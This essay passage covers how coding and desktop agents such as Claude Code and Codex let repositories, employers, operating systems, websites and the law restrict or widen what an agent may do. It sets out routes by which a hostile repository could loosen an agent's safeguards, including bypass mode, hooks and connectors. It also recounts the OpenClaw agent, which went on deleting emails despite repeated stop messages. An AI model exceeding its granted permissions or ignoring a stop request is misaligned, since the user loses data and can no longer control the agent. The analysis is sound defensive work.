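| Deny certain actions, or require approval for them | Less freedom | Applies it at once |
| Forbid bypass mode | Less freedom | Applies it |
| Stop file tools reading or writing outside the project | Less freedom | Applies it, even if the user's file doesn't |

The rule for bypass mode is fairly recent. According to Anthropic, before version 2.1.257 any settings file could turn on bypass mode, including one in a copied repository. Claude Code warns users before a session enters bypass mode, but doesn't show the warning again once they accept it. If the warning worked the same way in those earlier versions, someone who had accepted it in a safe container could later have entered bypass mode through a stranger's repository without being warned.

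Claude Code now also ignores auto and bypass mode when they are set in the user's personal file for the project. The user normally writes that file, but it sits inside the project folder, so a repository could include one of its own. If git, the version-control program, tracks the file as part of the repository, Claude Code also doesn't apply the file's allow rules until the user trusts the folder.

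A repository can still loosen some restrictions. As the table shows, it can start a session in the mode that lets the agent edit files, move them and create folders without asking. This doesn't apply to conversations started in the VS Code extension, which doesn't take its starting mode from repository settings.

Hooks, which run commands on the user's machine, are another exception. A user can turn off all hooks in their user settings, but Anthropic warns that a repository's settings file can turn them back on because it overrides the user's. To keep them off, the user has to disable them on the command line when starting the session. One kind of hook can also answer a permission prompt for the user, even if the user has written a rule that requires approval for that action. A deny rule gives stronger protection because it blocks the action without producing a prompt.

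A repository can loosen some of Claude Code's sandbox settings but not others. It can list commands to run outside the sandbox, and these entries take effect unless the employer requires the sandbox. The commands still go through the usual permission checks. A user can also forbid the agent to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, and since version 2.1.285 a repository can't reverse that choice.

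The asymmetric rule also assumes everyone agrees which of two settings is safer. Any settings file can turn off auto mode, and the session then starts in Manual mode, where the agent has to ask before most actions. Although this looks like a restriction, a repository that turns off auto mode may leave the user less safe, because auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's experiment.

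Anthropic has avoided this problem with another setting, which makes Claude Code deny any action that would otherwise need the user's approval. That gives the agent less freedom, but it also takes decisions away from the user. Claude Code accepts this setting from the user or the employer and ignores it when it comes from a repository.

### Codex protects different settings

Codex relies more on a single decision about whether the user trusts the project. If the user marks a project as untrusted, Codex ignores the project's settings, hooks and command rules, including rules that would have restricted the agent. Claude Code applies such restrictions straight away.

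Once the user trusts the project, most of its settings override the user's own. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists ten settings that Codex ignores in a repository's file even then, with a warning at startup. They fall into a few groups:

- where Codex sends its requests to the model, and which company provides the model
- which of the user's saved profiles is active
- which program Codex runs to notify the user
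- where Codex sends usage records
- one identifier that Codex attaches to requests for connected apps

OpenAI's reason is that a repository shouldn't be able to redirect a user's login details or run notification commands on their machine. If a stranger's file could change the address Codex uses to reach the model, Codex might send the user's code and login details to the stranger's server.

The list omits the approval policy and the sandbox mode, which determine how much the agent can do. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* names the same ten settings and describes these two separately, as ordinary settings. The approval policy can be set to `never` and the sandbox mode to `danger-full-access`. According to OpenAI's documentation in June 2026, a trusted repository could apparently set both values, even if the user had chosen stricter ones. An employer can rule out these values, but someone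 using Codex on a personal machine has no such protection. The list also omits the setting that holds the user's instructions to the automated reviewer.

OpenAI's approach is easier to understand because nearly everything depends on whether the user trusts the repository, but that also makes the decision more important. In Claude Code, a user who wrongly trusts a repository still keeps their own deny rules and can't end up in bypass mode as a result. In Codex, the same mistake may let the repository replace the user's approval policy.

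### The rule as sets

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. A *deny* rule blocks an action, an *ask* rule requires a person's approval, and an *allow* rule lets the action run without approval. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks all the deny rules first, then the ask rules and then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, even if a later rule is more specific. If one file denies every command that begins with `aws`, another file can't make an exception for `aws s3 ls`.

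Let *D*ᵤ, *D*ᵣ and *D*ₘ be the sets of actions that the user's, the repository's and the managed file deny. Let *Q* stand in the same way for actions that need approval, and *A* for actions that the files allow. The blocks and the approval requirements from all three files combine:

*D* = *D*ᵤ ∪ *D*ᵣ ∪ *D*ₘ

*Q* = *Q*ᵤ ∪ *Q*ᵣ ∪ *Q*ₘ

The repository's grants count only if the user has trusted the folder:

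*G* = *A*ᵤ ∪ *A*ₘ ∪ *A*ᵣ with trust

*G* = *A*ᵤ ∪ *A*ₘ without trust

Leaving hooks aside, the rules then let the agent perform these actions without asking:

*G* − (*D* ∪ *Q*)

A repository can't make an action run unasked by adding it to *A*ᵣ if the action is already in *D* or *Q*. Adding to *D*ᵣ or *Q*ᵣ can only make the final set smaller. For permission rules, this asymmetry follows from the order in which Claude Code checks them and doesn't depend on which file ranks higher.

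### An example with three files

Suppose a developer copies the repository of a web application and works on it in Manual mode. The user's file, the repository's file and the employer's managed file contain these rules:

| Action | User | Repository | Managed | Without trust | With trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the project's tests (`npm test`) | – | Allow | – | Asks | Runs |
| Save a version of the code (`git commit`) | – | – | Allow | Runs | Runs |
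| Send code to a shared server (`git push`) | Allow | Ask | – | Asks | Asks |
| Exchange data with a web address (`curl`) | Deny | Allow | – | Blocked | Blocked |
| Open the `.env` file | – | Deny | – | Blocked | Blocked |
| Operate a browser through a connector | – | Allow | Deny | Blocked | Blocked |
| Release a package to the public (`npm publish`) | – | – | – | Asks | Asks |

The set of blocked actions, *D*, contains `curl`, opening `.env` and operating the browser. *Q* contains only `git push`. With trust, the three files together allow `npm test`, `git commit`, `git push`, `curl` and operating the browser. Subtracting *D* and *Q* leaves `npm test` and `git commit`. Without trust, only `git commit` remains.

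Trusting the repository granted only one of the three permissions it requested. The user's rule blocked `curl`, and the employer's rule blocked the browser. The repository also made `git push` require approval in this project, although the user normally allows it.

If the user hadn't denied `curl`, trusting the folder would have let the agent send data to any web address without approval. The asymmetric rule protects only restrictions that somebody has written, and many users have probably never written one.

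Suppose the repository's file also selects bypass mode. Current versions of Claude Code ignore this, so the table stays the same. In a version that obeyed it, `npm publish` would run without approval, and so would nearly every other action that no rule mentions. The three blocked actions would stay blocked and `git push` would still need approval, because deny and ask rules also apply in bypass mode. A permission mode therefore grants far more than a list of commands does, which is a good reason to treat the two differently. A user can read three commands before agreeing to them but can't review everything that bypass mode permits.

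### Can a repository turn on browser or desktop control?

A repository most likely can't turn on Claude Code's built-in desktop control, because Claude Code stores that setting in the user's home directory, not in the repository. Even if the feature were on, the agent would still need macOS permissions and the user's approval for each application.

However, a repository can bring its own browser control. It can include a file named `.mcp.json` that lists connectors, some of which operate a browser. Puppeteer, a connector that Anthropic uses in its examples, can open and navigate web pages. The repository can also include an allow rule that covers everything the connector does.

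In Claude Code, the user has to trust the folder and approve the repository's connector. The agent could then operate the connector's browser in Manual mode without asking again. This browser might have none of the user's logins, which would limit the damage, but that depends on how the repository configures it.

Microsoft warns that once a user trusts a project in VS Code, connectors defined in the project's files inherit that trust and may start without a separate prompt. Starting a connector can mean running a program on the user's machine. Microsoft therefore advises users to open unfamiliar projects in Restricted Mode, which limits what the project can run, and to inspect its connectors, hooks and automated tasks before trusting it.

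Codex is harder to assess because OpenAI doesn't explain whether a trusted repository could turn browser or desktop control back on after the user had turned it off. OpenAI lists both among the features that an administrator can turn off for everyone, and feature settings aren't on the list of settings that Codex ignores in repository files. Turning these features back on wouldn't approve any website. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes the user's browser settings and website approvals as separate controls. The user would also still have to approve each desktop application.

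A repository can more easily remove these abilities than grant them. A shared rule in Claude Code can deny every MCP tool, which should include desktop control, since Anthropic packages it as an MCP server. A team that handles customer records might want this rule so that nobody's agent can read them off the screen while working on the project.

### Is workspace trust enough?

Workspace trust has to be the main safeguard when a repository can widen an agent's access. How well it works depends on what users see when they decide whether to trust the repository and on what happens afterwards.

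Claude Code's trust dialog lists the allow rules and extra folders that the repository would activate. Since version 2.1.246, if a user moves a running session into an untrusted folder, the list also includes hooks and *helper commands*, programs named in the settings that Claude Code runs for tasks such as refreshing a login. A list is much more useful than asking whether the user trusts the repository's authors, because the user can object to specific items.

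But the list doesn't show what the rules would let the agent run. Like the prompt for `python3 setup.py`, an allow rule for `npm test` doesn't show the script behind the command, which the repository defines. Users are also asked to approve the rules before they have had a chance to look around the project with the agent's help. People approve most of the prompts they see, and there is little reason to expect them to be more careful with one they must answer before starting work.

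In Anthropic's Claude Code, trust in a repository doesn't extend to other repositories nested inside it, so code included this way needs its own approval. If a user starts Claude Code in their home directory, which may contain all their projects, the trust they grant lasts only for that session.

Claude Code records trust as a single yes for a folder's location, and Codex stores "trusted" or "untrusted" for each project's path. Neither record shows which version of the settings the user saw, and neither company describes asking the user again when those settings change.

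Suppose a developer trusts a repository whose only allow rule covers `npm test`. A contributor later adds a rule that allows `curl`, and the developer downloads the update. Because the folder is still trusted, Claude Code would most likely apply the new rule without asking the developer to approve it, possibly in the middle of a session.

A program could close much of this gap by saving the list of grants that the user approved. It would compare each new version of the file with that list and ask again only if the file had added an allow rule (to *A*ᵣ) or dropped a restriction (from *D*ᵣ or *Q*ᵣ). Teams probably change these rules rarely, so this would add few prompts, and each could show only what changed. The comparison wouldn't detect a change to the test script itself. A sandbox protects better against that because it limits what the script can do, whatever the script contains.

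**Sessions without a dialog.** The trust dialog never appears when developers run Claude Code from scripts, where nobody is present to answer it. Claude Code then skips the repository's allow rules unless the user has already trusted that exact folder, but the repository's hooks can still run. Anthropic advises people to decide what a repository may run before using a script on code they didn't write. It also offers an option that makes Claude Code leave out the project's settings files and connectors.

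That option is also a sensible starting point for a stranger's repository, since the user loses little by ignoring a configuration they never asked for. Within a team, there is a good case for letting the repository allow a few specific commands, provided each person sees them first and again when they change. The case for letting it choose a mode that skips approvals is much weaker, because a developer who wants that mode can quickly select it on their own machine.

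## What should employers, operating-system makers, websites and the law be able to overrule?

Employers, operating-system makers, websites and the law can each stop something that the user has approved. They are harder to avoid than a repository's settings, which a developer who distrusts the repository can leave out when running the agent. As with deny rules, one refusal is enough to block an action. If an employee sends an agent to buy printer paper on Amazon, the employer may allow the browser tool and macOS may permit the clicks, but Amazon can still turn the agent away.

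Giving another party a veto may prevent some harm, but it also lets someone with different interests block what the user wants. The case for letting a party overrule the user is strongest when that party, or someone it is responsible for, would bear the loss.

### Employers

An employer usually owns the computer, accounts and files that an agent uses at work. If a hijacked agent sends out customer records, the customers will hold the company responsible, and the employee who approved the access had no right to accept that risk on the customers' behalf. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company that decides why and how to use personal data must keep it secure, whichever employee is running the agent. One hostile page may also reach many employees' agents on the same day, a danger that the employer can see but individual employees can't.

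Employers can use managed settings to restrict what agents do. In Claude Code, an administrator can forbid bypass mode, block the connectors that operate a browser, or make the organisation's permission rules the only ones that apply. Codex administrators can turn off browser and desktop control for everyone.

A restriction is useful only if the people it binds can't edit it. Anthropic reserves some settings for the managed level, which administrators control. If these settings appear in a user's or repository's file, Claude Code ignores them and shows a warning. One of them lists the prices a company pays for each model. On Windows, administrators usually put settings in the registry, but Claude Code ignores the price list there if it is in the part that users can change. When a company sends the list from a server, each session uses standard prices until it has fetched the list. Wrong prices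 for a short time do little harm, but an administrator should check whether a security restriction sent the same way also takes effect late.

Employers can also restrict which models their staff use. This affects safety, because some models resist prompt injection far better than others. If a company tests Claude Opus 5 and adds it to the list of permitted models, the list also permits Opus 5.5 by default, even though the company hasn't tested it. Since version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, administrators can require an exact match or block a particular model, and users can't undo either choice.

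Not every lock makes the agent safer. When several settings files limit how much effort a model can spend on a task, Claude Code applies the lowest limit, so no file can weaken another. Making the organisation's permission rules the only ones has a different effect, because it also discards restrictions that users and repositories have added. In the earlier example with three files, it would change the outcome for three actions, assuming the user trusts the folder and works in Manual mode:

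| Action | Rule that no longer counts | With all three files | With the employer's rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the project's tests (`npm test`) | The repository's permission | Runs | Asks |
| Exchange data with a web address (`curl`) | The user's ban | Blocked | Asks |
| Open the `.env` file | The repository's ban | Blocked | Runs |

The last row is the worrying one because manual mode doesn't ask before reading a file, so the agent could now open the file that holds the project's passwords. An administrator can prevent this by copying the repository's ban into the managed file, but only if they know the ban exists.

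The main objection to employers' locks is that the worker knows the task better than the administrator does. A ban on browser tools may suit someone who handles payroll but hinder someone who tests web pages. People also find ways around rules that get in their way. Claude Code's desktop control isn't available on the plans that companies buy, so a worker who wants it has a reason to use a personal subscription. If they use that subscription on a company laptop, a settings file on the laptop should still apply, but settings from the company's online console probably wouldn't. Neither would apply on the worker's own computer.

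Administrators can also choose the wrong restriction. For example, an administrator who distrusts automated review might turn off auto mode and require manual approval for everything. This could leave the company less protected, because people caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did in Anthropic's experiment.

Employers have a claim to decide which data and sites an agent can reach, and whether it may do anything without review. Their claim to overrule a worker is much weaker when the worker wants stricter limits than the company's. Someone who must answer for a mistake on a production system should be able to add their own bans, and a setting that discards those bans prevents this.

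### Apple and Full Disk Access

Employers can set rules only for their own staff, but an operating-system maker can enforce a limit on every program on the computer, including an agent whose developer has no interest in limiting it.

macOS already requires programs to get the user's consent before opening certain places. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* lists Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive and network volumes. *Full Disk Access* is a much broader permission, separate from the two that let an agent see the screen and click. As Shivam (2026), in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*, explains, it covers other applications' data, including Mail, Messages and Safari, as well as backups and some administrative settings. Backup software needs this breadth. A program can't grant itself the permission through its code, so the user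 has to add it in System Settings.

People often grant Full Disk Access for convenience. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025), an independent guide, suggests trying it first when an application has trouble opening folders, because that is usually simplest. The guide adds that this can leave many applications with access they don't need, and recommends checking the list from time to time. An agent that runs in a terminal can benefit from an old grant, because macOS traces a program's request back to the application that started it. A user who once gave the terminal Full Disk Access for a backup script may have given it to a coding agent as well.

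On 2 October 2026, Apple announced that users would have to take "very explicit user action" before an application could get Full Disk Access. *Apple to tighten Mac data controls against AI agents and third-party apps* (Lung, 2026) reports that Apple named no products but linked the change to increasingly autonomous agents. Apple said it was making the change because some developers were using the permission in ways that users didn't fully understand, and because access to messages can compromise the privacy of the other people in a conversation (also reported in Help Net Security's *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*, 2026).

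The second reason is the better argument for overruling a user. A friend who sent a private message never agreed to let an agent read it, and the user can't agree on the friend's behalf. But Apple's remedy doesn't fit this reason well, because only the user sees the warning, and if the user accepts it, the friend has no more protection than before.

The new control appeared in a test version, macOS 27.3 beta 2. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*, which relies on screenshots a user posted, reports that a warning now tells users the Mac won't be able to protect their data from the application. The warning lists what the application could do, such as read, change, delete and export all data, and view hidden and recently deleted photos. The user has to review and accept these items. Engadget gives no date for the general release.

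This screen is more informative than most approval prompts because it describes the consequences of granting a permission, not just the permission's name. It should also appear rarely, so users are less likely to be tired of it. Apple has made the permission harder to grant by accident but hasn't narrowed it, so a single approval still covers everything on the disk and lasts until the user reverses it. Someone who wants an agent to sort a single folder may accept the warning to get the job done.

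A second reported change would matter more for agents. Cross (2026), in *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control*, writes that the same beta, released on 16 November, split the "Device Control and Data Access" permission into "System & App Protection Override" and "Accessibility". If so, a user could let an agent click and type without also lifting the protections around other applications' data. Cross's article calls for caution because it appeared on a small news site, Auton AI News, and its links for Apple and Google go only to the companies' home pages. Engadget describes the warning in the same beta but doesn't mention a split. Cross also claims that users can now limit an agent to particular applications or folders, but that doesn't follow from the split.

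### Who let Muse read the messages?

Apple's announcement came days after a dispute over Muse, the assistant that Meta launched in September 2026. Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., noticed that the Muse app on his Mac had read his messages, although he thought he had denied it permission. Meta replied that the feature is opt-in and that Aten must have granted access. According to Shivam, Meta says users have to turn on both Full Disk Access in macOS and a Messages connector inside Muse. Apple hasn't said the dispute prompted its change.

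Neither Engadget nor Shivam reports independent evidence of which settings were on, so their accounts don't show who was right. Both sides could be partly right, because a person can turn on Full Disk Access to let an assistant find documents without realising that it also exposes years of conversations. macOS then no longer blocks the assistant from reading the messages, and the only remaining barrier is the connector switch, which Meta designed and Meta's software enforces. Even if that switch worked as Meta describes, Aten couldn't easily check it, and Meta couldn't easily prove what he had understood when he set it.

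Muse isn't unusual in needing access to the whole disk for this. In August, OpenAI added an opt-in feature to ChatGPT for the Mac that reads, summarises and sends text messages, and it also requires Full Disk Access. Lung reports OpenAI's claim that more than 35 million people use its agent tools, up from 10 million in July. Apple could reduce the risk for many of these people by offering a permission for Messages alone. Currently, even an honest developer who wants only the messages has to request access to the whole disk, and Apple warns users that this request is excessive.

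### A gatekeeper with its own assistant

Cross reports that Google launched desktop control for Gemini subscribers on 19 November, joining other companies whose agents operate Macs. Gemini works in a background window with a live preview, and users choose which applications it can use and confirm sensitive steps. According to Cross, Google warns in its documentation that Gemini can read multi-factor authentication codes, the one-time codes that many sites send in addition to a password. These codes protect an account because a thief who has the password usually lacks the phone. An agent that can see both the login page and the message with the code removes that separation. Gemini also backs up files during a task, but the backups expire within 24 hours or when the user enters a new prompt, so a user who notices a damaged file two days later can't rely on them.

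Apple has good reasons to warn people about such access, but it also makes Siri, which competes with these products and is built into the operating system. Outside developers have to send users to a screen stating that their Mac can't protect them from the developer's product, while Apple doesn't need to do this for Siri. Even if the warning is accurate, it could steer people towards Apple's assistant.

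Engadget notes, however, that Apple markets some Macs, such as the Mac Studio, for running local AI models and agents, so it would lose sales if it made agents useless. The current change also leaves the decision with the user, which limits how much Apple can exploit it.

One can judge Apple's neutrality by whether it treats its own agent and outside agents alike. If Siri can read a user's messages and act on them, Apple should explain this as plainly as it does for Muse or ChatGPT, and let people refuse as easily. If Apple builds a narrower, safer way to reach Messages, outside developers should be able to use it on the same terms. A platform owner that kept the narrow route for itself and left rivals with the broad, frightening one would be using a safety control to win customers.

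### Windows gives the agent its own identity

Microsoft is instead trying the separate accounts described earlier, which let Windows distinguish an agent from the person who uses it. An agent can then start with few rights and receive more one by one. According to Shivam, Microsoft is also developing contained MCP servers, which are connectors that run under the agent's account and can't reach the user's files, settings, saved logins or open applications unless someone grants access. A separate account keeps limiting the agent during every task, whereas Apple's warning has no further effect once the user accepts it.

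Microsoft's design protects people only from agents that use it, because a program that the user installs and starts in the ordinary way still runs with the user's own rights. On Copilot+ PCs, a newer class of Windows machine, a settings page called AI Components already lists the models built into Windows features and lets users remove them. It doesn't list models that people run through outside programs such as Ollama or OpenClaw.

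OpenClaw, which isn't a Microsoft product, has its own permission settings on Windows. During setup, the user picks a read-only, standard or full-access profile and can then adjust individual permissions, for example by always allowing location but requiring approval before each screen capture. These choices are more detailed than anything in Apple's warning. But they are part of OpenClaw's own software, so they protect the user only if that software works properly, just as the Messages switch depends on Muse.

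Microsoft also sells an assistant, Copilot, and the same test applies to it. If Copilot works from a restricted account while rivals run with the user's full rights, the rivals are riskier but may be able to do more. Requiring every agent to use a restricted account would improve safety, but it would also give Microsoft power over its competitors' products.

### Can a website refuse an agent that the user has sent?

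A website has to deal with the consequences of what an agent does on it. A shop may have to refund an order that a hijacked agent placed, and it can't easily tell whether the customer or the agent clicked. But the customer is entitled to use their account, and people don't normally need a shop's approval to choose a browser.

The leading case is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, in the American federal courts. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The user's own browser exchanges data with Amazon throughout. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that Amazon had refused permission before Comet's release. Perplexity then declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would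 have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon while the case continued. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. The users' permission did not change her conclusion, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The order never took effect because the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, put it on hold the following week, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)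 reports.

On 4 August, the appeals court overturned the order. The hacking law punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, so the judges first had to decide who had accessed Amazon's computers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), Perplexity argued that none of its computers had done so and that any intention to enter a page such as the checkout was the user's. The court agreed that the user was the one gaining access. It treated the assistant as a tool, which can't be the person the law punishes. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users of AI browsers criminals.

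The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* describes this as the first such ruling by a federal appeals court. The ruling is also narrow. Ropes & Gray stresses that it depended on how Perplexity had built its product, and that it left open what would happen if a company's own servers contacted the website directly. A court could therefore rule differently on an agent that browses from its developer's cloud servers, even if the user gave it the same instruction. This distinction is arbitrary from the user's point of view, but it at least identifies who is connecting to the website.

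The court also noted that Amazon could still enforce its terms of service. In an earlier case, LinkedIn accused hiQ Labs, a data company, of breaking the hacking law by collecting public profiles. The company won an appeal on that claim, but the lower court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

Amazon has since turned to that route. On 10 September, the appeals court refused to reconsider its August ruling (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about its servers (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing in November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's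 own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If Perplexity's servers contact Amazon directly when people use those devices, the reasoning of the August ruling wouldn't protect the company there.

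Under American hacking law, in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers, a user's consent is probably enough when the user's own browser accesses the site. Consent doesn't settle whether the agent's developer has broken some other law, and the website still doesn't have to let the agent in.

### What Amazon objects to

Amazon began blocking Muse in September. People who had sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". That wording places the breach with the customer, so a user who keeps sending an agent to a site that refuses it may risk losing their account as well as the order.

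Constantin lists Amazon's reasons. Amazon said Meta hadn't told it that Muse would use the store. It also said that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, appears to capture and store customers' login details, and copies account data. Amazon further objected that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages and show people products without considering their history. Meta had already said at Muse's launch that the assistant can't see passwords or payment methods and that anything a user shares goes into secure storage.

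These reasons differ in weight. If an agent stores logins carelessly, a thief could empty many accounts at once, and Amazon would have to deal with the angry customers. A shop that can't tell agents from people also can't add a check for agents, such as a second confirmation before an expensive order. Losing control over which products a customer sees is a commercial loss, and the customer may have chosen an agent to escape that control. Perplexity told reporters that Amazon objected because agents don't look at its ads.

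Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But a delivery app puts restaurants on its own menu and takes a cut, so the comparison fits less well when a customer who already has an account asks an agent to make one particular purchase. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity, argues that users, not the developer, operate such a tool. The appeals court similarly wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice".

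Much of the dispute is about whether agents should identify themselves. Websites can protect themselves and their customers much better if agents do, but a website can then block an identified agent for any reason, including a bad one. Perplexity refused to identify its assistant, and Amazon's later treatment of Muse suggests that Perplexity had reason to expect a block. Neither side is likely to give way alone. A fair exchange would require agents to identify themselves and allow websites to refuse only actions that put the site or other people at risk. A bank could then insist that a person approve each transfer, but a shop couldn't block an agent merely for skipping its advertisements. Websites have no commercial reason to accept that limit voluntarily, so imposing it would probably take legislation.

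### What the law requires

The law can overrule all the other parties, including the user. It can also settle disputes that they can't, such as whether Apple must treat rival assistants as it treats its own.

The best-known legal duty of human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard, override or reverse that output, and interrupt the system. They also need to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. For systems that identify people remotely by their bodies or faces, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

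Organisations that use high-risk systems also have duties under Article 26, which requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Telling a junior employee to approve every request would not meet this requirement.

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose. The Act's list of high-risk purposes includes hiring, education, credit scoring and access to essential public services, but not general form-filling or web-page testing. If a recruiter tells a general desktop agent to open 200 job applications and rank the candidates, the company can take on the duties of the system's provider, even though the developer never sold it for hiring. Few employees would guess that such a request could have this effect, which gives employers another reason to set limits in advance.

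These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. People catch few dangerous commands at approval prompts, so a company might oversee an agent more effectively by having a model review single actions and a person check the outcome before it affects anyone. The article requires effective oversight by people, so neither a model alone nor a person who can refuse actions but almost never does would be enough.

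The AI Act leaves most of the everyday risks of browser and desktop control to other laws. An agent that leaks a mailbox isn't high-risk under the Act just because the leak does serious harm. Data-protection law comes closer to covering such leaks. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so someone who lets an agent read a friend's messages at home probably breaks no rule. The exemption doesn't cover the companies that supply the means for such activity, so Meta or OpenAI could owe duties to the friend even when the user doesn't. Those duties would address Apple's concern about correspondents better than a warning to the user.

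Courts may also have to decide whether a setting does what its label says. A lawsuit filed in California on 27 November 2026 accuses Perplexity of collecting the full address of every page that Comet users visited, even after they had turned off access to their browsing history and while they weren't using the assistant. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* reports that the two plaintiffs want to represent other users across the United States and are seeking $5,000 for each violation of California's privacy law. Perplexity hadn't filed a response by 30 November, and no court has ruled on the claims. If they are true, Perplexity overruled its users' choice without telling them, and the employer, Apple and the websites couldn't easily have noticed because they would have seen an ordinary browser.

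Whether people get desktop control at all can depend on where they live. In June 2026, OpenAI's manual for Codex excluded the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland from the feature "at launch", without giving a reason. The AI Act alone wouldn't explain the exclusion, because neither the United Kingdom nor Switzerland has adopted it. For a developer in Zurich, the effect was the same as a ban, but no authority had announced one and the developer had nobody to appeal to.

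## Who can stop an agent that is already acting?

An employer, Apple or a website can block an action when the agent attempts it. Otherwise, the agent continues until it finishes or someone stops it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a way to interrupt high-risk systems, but most browser and desktop agents aren't covered, so what a person can stop depends largely on the product.

### What a stop control needs

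A stop control is useful only if all of these are true:

- The person knows that the agent is acting.
- They can reach the control from where they are.
- The control works at once.
- They can undo what the agent has already done, or at least trace it.

Noticing a problem, reaching the control and waiting for it to work all take time, and the agent keeps acting meanwhile. If it takes *k* harmful actions per second and the three delays last *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ seconds, the number of harmful actions it completes is:

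*N* = *k* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃)

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes two emails per second. Its owner notices after 30 seconds, needs two minutes to get to the computer, and presses a key that stops the agent one second later. By then the agent has deleted 302 emails. A key that worked instantly would have saved two of them, while a working stop button on the owner's phone, which takes five seconds to reach, would have saved 230.

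The harm from those actions depends on whether the owner can reverse them. An owner can restore 302 emails from a trash folder in a few minutes but can't reliably recall 302 that an agent has sent. A record of the recipients would at least let the owner warn them.

### Claude Code's notice, Esc key and lock

While working on each message from the user, Claude Code shows a macOS notification the first time it uses the computer, to tell the user that Claude is using the computer and that Esc will stop it. It shows another when it finishes. Someone who has left the desk will miss both, and if the work takes a long time, the first may have appeared an hour before anything goes wrong.

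A user can stop the agent by pressing Esc in any application. Ctrl+C also works, but only in the terminal, which is usually behind the program the agent is using. A user who had to find the terminal first would be competing with the agent for the mouse.

In most programs, Esc also closes an open dialog. Claude Code intercepts the key press so that it never reaches the program on the screen. Anthropic says this prevents prompt injection from using the key to dismiss dialogs. It also prevents a user who stops the agent in a hurry from closing a warning they needed to read.

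A session takes the screen lock with its first desktop action and keeps it until the session exits, even if the task is finished or the user has pressed Esc. Any other session that tries to use the screen gets an error naming the session that holds the lock. Someone who sees the pointer move can therefore tell which session is responsible, and no other session can take over the screen when they press Esc. The lock covers only desktop control, so other sessions can still run shell commands or use connectors.

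Pressing Esc stops the agent's clicks and keystrokes but doesn't reverse anything they have already done. An upload that the agent started in another program may continue.

In the Claude desktop application, a user can press a stop button or type a correction while the agent works. According to Anthropic, the stop button interrupts the agent immediately, but a typed correction lets the current action continue and is read before the next step. If the agent is already deleting the wrong folder, a typed correction arrives too late to prevent it.

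### The OpenClaw email incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence, found that she could not stop her OpenClaw agent by messaging it. The agent was running on a Mac mini, and she was giving it instructions from her phone. According to her posts of 23 February, which Willison reproduced, she had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and not to act until she said so.

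This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more. Yue said her instruction was lost in the process. The agent then began deleting emails.

Yue's screenshots show four messages in four minutes. At 6:00 pm she asked what the agent was doing, then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, and she ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

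OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, puts the loss at hundreds of emails, but its summary is AI-generated. PC Gamer (2026) attributes the story to Yue. The evidence that the deletion happened is good, since she published the conversation and had little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake, but all of it comes from her.

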